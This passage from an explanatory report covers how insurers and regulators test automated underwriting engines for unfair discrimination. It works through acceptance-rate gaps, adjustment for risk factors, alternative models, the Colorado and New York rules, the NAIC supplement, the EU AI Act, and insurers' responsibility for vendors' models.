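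Chance can account for a gap like this in a small sample. With 100 applicants in each group, the 12-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 25 points. With 1,000 in each, the interval runs from about 8 to 16 points.

**Account for permitted risk factors.** Even a gap too large for chance does not prove that the engine treats similar people differently:

| | Group A | Group B |
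| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with no recent accident | 50% | 80% |
| Accepted, if no recent accident | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted, if a recent accident | 40% | 40% |
| Accepted overall | 60% | 72% |

The groups' different accident records explain the whole gap. An engine can also accept two groups at the same overall rate while treating applicants with similar records differently. Suppose 90% of group A had no recent accident, and the engine accepted 76% of them and 36% of the others in the group. It would accept 72% of group A overall, for a ratio of 1.00, but it would accept group A's members four percentage points less often than members of group B with the same kind of record.

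An analyst who adjusts for enough factors can make almost any gap between groups disappear, because some of those factors may be proxies for group membership. Accident records can also be wrong more often for one group, if the matching software mixes up people who share a common surname. The insurer should therefore report the gap before and after adjustment, and justify each factor it adjusts for.

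Testers also need to compare prices with claims. If groups A and B both pay an average of $1,000, but claims average $600 for group A and $700 for group B, group A is getting worse value. This check covers only people who bought a policy.

**Look for an alternative.** If a gap remains, or if a permitted factor explains it, the insurer can test other versions of the engine. Suppose it gets these results per 10,000 applications:

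| Version | Gap in acceptance | Wrong acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current engine | 12 points | 200 |
| Without credit history | 7 points | 204 |
| Without credit or accident history | 2 points | 320 |

At the $2,000 per wrong acceptance used earlier, dropping credit history costs $8,000, or 80 cents per application. Dropping accident history as well raises the cost to $24 per application. An insurer would find it hard to defend keeping credit history to save 80 cents. It could make a good case for keeping accident history, but only if it has run the comparison.

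### Who gets the fast route

Two groups can have the same acceptance rate even if more applicants from one group drop out before a decision. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The engine decides 500 applications from group A at once and 700 from group B, because more people in group A have records that are missing or hard to match. It refers the rest to underwriters. If a fifth of referred applicants give up waiting, 100 people leave from group A and 60 from group B. The insurer then accepts 90% of those who remain in each group, or 810 people from group A and 846 from group B.

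A test that uses only completed applications will show 90% for both groups. The analyst has to start with everyone who applied and record who got an instant decision, how long the others waited and how many withdrew.

In life insurance, people who rarely see a doctor, sometimes because they can't afford to, may have too few medical records to qualify for the fast route. An insurer can adjust for health when it compares final prices, but adjusting for missing records when it tests access to the fast route would hide the disadvantage to poorer applicants that the test is meant to find.

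### Colorado and New York

Colorado has gone furthest in putting this kind of test into insurance law. A 2021 statute covers external consumer data, such as credit histories and purchasing habits, and the algorithms that use them. It bars insurers from using either in a way that correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome, if that outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An unequal outcome alone does not break the law, but showing that a feature predicts claims does not automatically justify one. The statute exempts most commercial insurance but covers small business owners' policies with premiums of up to $10,000 a year, so it could apply to the bicycle shop.

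The state's insurance division applies the statute one line of business at a time. Its governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023 and requires a documented system for overseeing external data and models, including how the insurer tests them. Amendments that took effect on 15 October 2025 extended the regulation to private car insurance and health benefit plans.

A separate 2023 draft specified a test for life insurers. They would have estimated race from names and addresses, then examined individual variables if there was a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates or 5% in premiums. The 12-point gap in the earlier example would have triggered that examination. NAIC (2026) lists state measures as of 1 May and, for Colorado, cites the amended governance regulation but no separate testing rule. Insurers there must have a way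 of testing, but they still have considerable freedom in choosing it.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, is broader but less binding. It covers underwriting and pricing across all lines, and sets out how the state's financial regulator interprets existing law. It describes an assessment in three stages:

1. The insurer checks whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
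2. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, it must change what it does.
3. If there is one, it searches for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs.

The letter suggests several measures, including the ratio of acceptance rates, but sets no pass mark. Its third stage is more demanding than the traditional actuarial defence, because an insurer that has shown credit history predicts claims must still look for a less harmful alternative.

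### What examiners in other states will ask

Most states that have acted on insurers' use of AI have followed NAIC's 2023 model bulletin, which 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted by May 2026. The bulletin applies existing insurance law to AI. Under it, each insurer should have a written programme for using AI responsibly, with senior managers accountable to the board. In Connecticut's version, the programme should cover methods for finding errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, and its controls should be stricter where the possible harm to consumers is greater. Connecticut also requires insurers based there to certify compliance every year, which the NAIC text does not, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024).

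The bulletin lets insurers choose their own tests, so an insurer could have a written programme without anyone comparing acceptance rates. With its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the NAIC is trying to find out what insurers actually do. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the supplement is a set of questions examiners can use, not a new law, certification or rating system. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began piloting it in March 2026. Some added it to examinations already planned, and others sent it out as a questionnaire.

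Version 5.0, published in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect.
- Exhibit B covers the written programme, including whether people independent of the developers test the models.
- Exhibit C covers each high-risk model, with its limitations, its last test date and the insurer's checks for unfair discrimination.
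- Exhibit D lists the data behind a model, from aerial images to credit-type scores, and names the supplier of each.

This version treats the generalized linear model, the standard pricing tool, as a form of machine learning and counts it separately. This closes a loophole, because a simple table of price factors can contain a proxy as easily as a complicated model.

Weak testing could still satisfy the supplement. It requires the insurer to discuss its tests but does not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap matters. One insurer could report a raw ratio of 0.83, while another with the same raw gap could adjust for other factors and report no gap. The insurer also sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk. Examiners can check that label by requesting a list of all the models and the insurer's assessment of each one's risk before any controls.

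Edin Imsirovic, of the insurance rating agency AM Best, told the working group in August that insurers asked about governance most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He would look instead for an example of a person challenging and changing a result, and for monitoring that led the insurer to act. An examiner could apply the same standard to fairness testing by asking for a test that led the insurer to change a feature or a threshold. If an insurer has run 40 tests and changed nothing, its engine may be very good, or the tests may be designed so that no engine could fail them.

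Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the project before the pilot started. NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment. The working group would then consider a seventh version for adoption at the autumn 2026 national meeting. Adoption would give examiners in different states a common set of questions, but the exhibits are optional, and regulators can cut or add to them.

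Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI used in underwriting and claims, and insurers would need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Ongoing testing would improve on a yearly certificate, because both the engine and the people who apply can change many times in a year.

California's insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI systems, how they govern those systems and the role of vendors. Answers are due by 30 December 2026. A public workshop on 15 December will cover fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for technology they buy, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

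Federal policy could limit what the states do. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court and had said it would not target laws that protect consumers. Insurance regulators can also rely on rating and unfair-practice laws that are much older than AI.

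### Life and health cover under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems intended to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health cover. Motor insurance, home insurance and policies for businesses are outside this category. A system that prices a €20-a-month life policy is therefore subject to much stricter rules than one that refuses someone compulsory car insurance, even though that person could lose their job as a result.

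The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An insurer that uses the system must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use, then monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The amended text that Parliament adopted in June postpones them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

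The same amendments may make testing easier. They allow companies to process personal data to detect and correct harmful biases in systems of any risk level, if this is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place. A motor insurer checking whether its engine disadvantages an ethnic group has had to weigh that aim against strict limits on using ethnicity data.

For systems outside the high-risk category, such as those for motor and home insurance, the main guidance is an opinion that EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, covering fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations and human oversight. EIOPA expects stronger controls where a system could do more harm. The opinion creates no new duties, so its effect on a car insurer will depend on how closely the national supervisor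 examines the insurer's systems.

### Who answers for an engine made of other firms' parts

A single decision may involve a managing agent that runs the engine, a vendor that built the model and a supplier that sold the data. Regulators in the US and the EU hold the insurer responsible first. In its bulletin, Connecticut expects an insurer's programme to cover AI systems developed by other firms as well as its own. New York's letter bars insurers from relying on a vendor's assurance that its product does not discriminate. EIOPA holds insurers responsible for systems they buy.

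This is a sensible rule for applicants, who cannot be expected to work out which of four companies went wrong. But the insurer may be answering for things it cannot see:

| Firm | What it controls | What the insurer needs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing agent | The application form and often the engine | Every application, including those declined or abandoned |
| Model vendor | The training data, features and updates | Test results by group, and warning of each change |
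| Data supplier | The records and the matching rules | Error and match rates by group, and warning when a field changes meaning |

The managing agent's records are the easiest to overlook. An agent normally reports the policies it has sold, because those determine the premium and the claims. An insurer that receives only those reports cannot count declined applicants, so it cannot calculate even the simple ratio of 0.83. The insurer should find this gap before an examiner does, because the NAIC supplement specifically covers AI used by managing agents.

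An insurer can test some of the models it buys without seeing inside them. Suppose a vendor sells a risk score but keeps its features secret. The insurer can run 50,000 old applications with the score, run them again with a neutral value in its place, and compare the gap in acceptance rates between groups. If the gap is 4 percentage points with the neutral value and 12 with the score, the score accounts for 8 points. The insurer still can't tell whether a single feature causes the problem or whether the vendor could fix it. It needs the vendor to answer both questions to complete New York's third stage.

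The NAIC's model bulletin therefore suggests contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive audit reports, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' enquiries. Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls the insurer can put in place itself. A small insurer has little leverage over a data supplier that most of the market uses. A general promise to "comply with all applicable laws" is easier to get, but while it lets the insurer sue a vendor that breaks it, it doesn't provide evidence to show an examiner.

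An insurer can check whether its contracts with suppliers would get it the records a regulator might request by rehearsing an examination. It picks a group of applicants whom the engine declined last year and asks each supplier for the version of the model that was running, the data it supplied, its latest test results by group and a list of changes since. If a supplier refuses or a record is missing, the insurer should negotiate a right to the information, run the test itself or stop using the product for automatic declines. For high-risk systems in the EU, the AI Act helps with the negotiation because it requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. An insurer that sells such a system under its own name or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

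Even with good contracts, each insurer sees only its own customers. If ten car insurers buy the same score and it rates one group's driving as worse than it is, a driver in that group cannot avoid the error by switching among them. Imsirovic raised the same concern about shared vendors, whose weaknesses can affect many insurers at once. According to Alston & Bird (2026), NAIC is working on a registry of vendors that supply models and data to insurers, which would give regulators a view of those products. The proposal was still under development in August 2026 (Willkie, *NAIC Report 2026 Summer National Meeting*, 2026). With a registry, regulators would at least know which other insurers to contact when one finds a biased score. The registry would also have to include the vendors' results by group to spare each insurer from repeating the same test.
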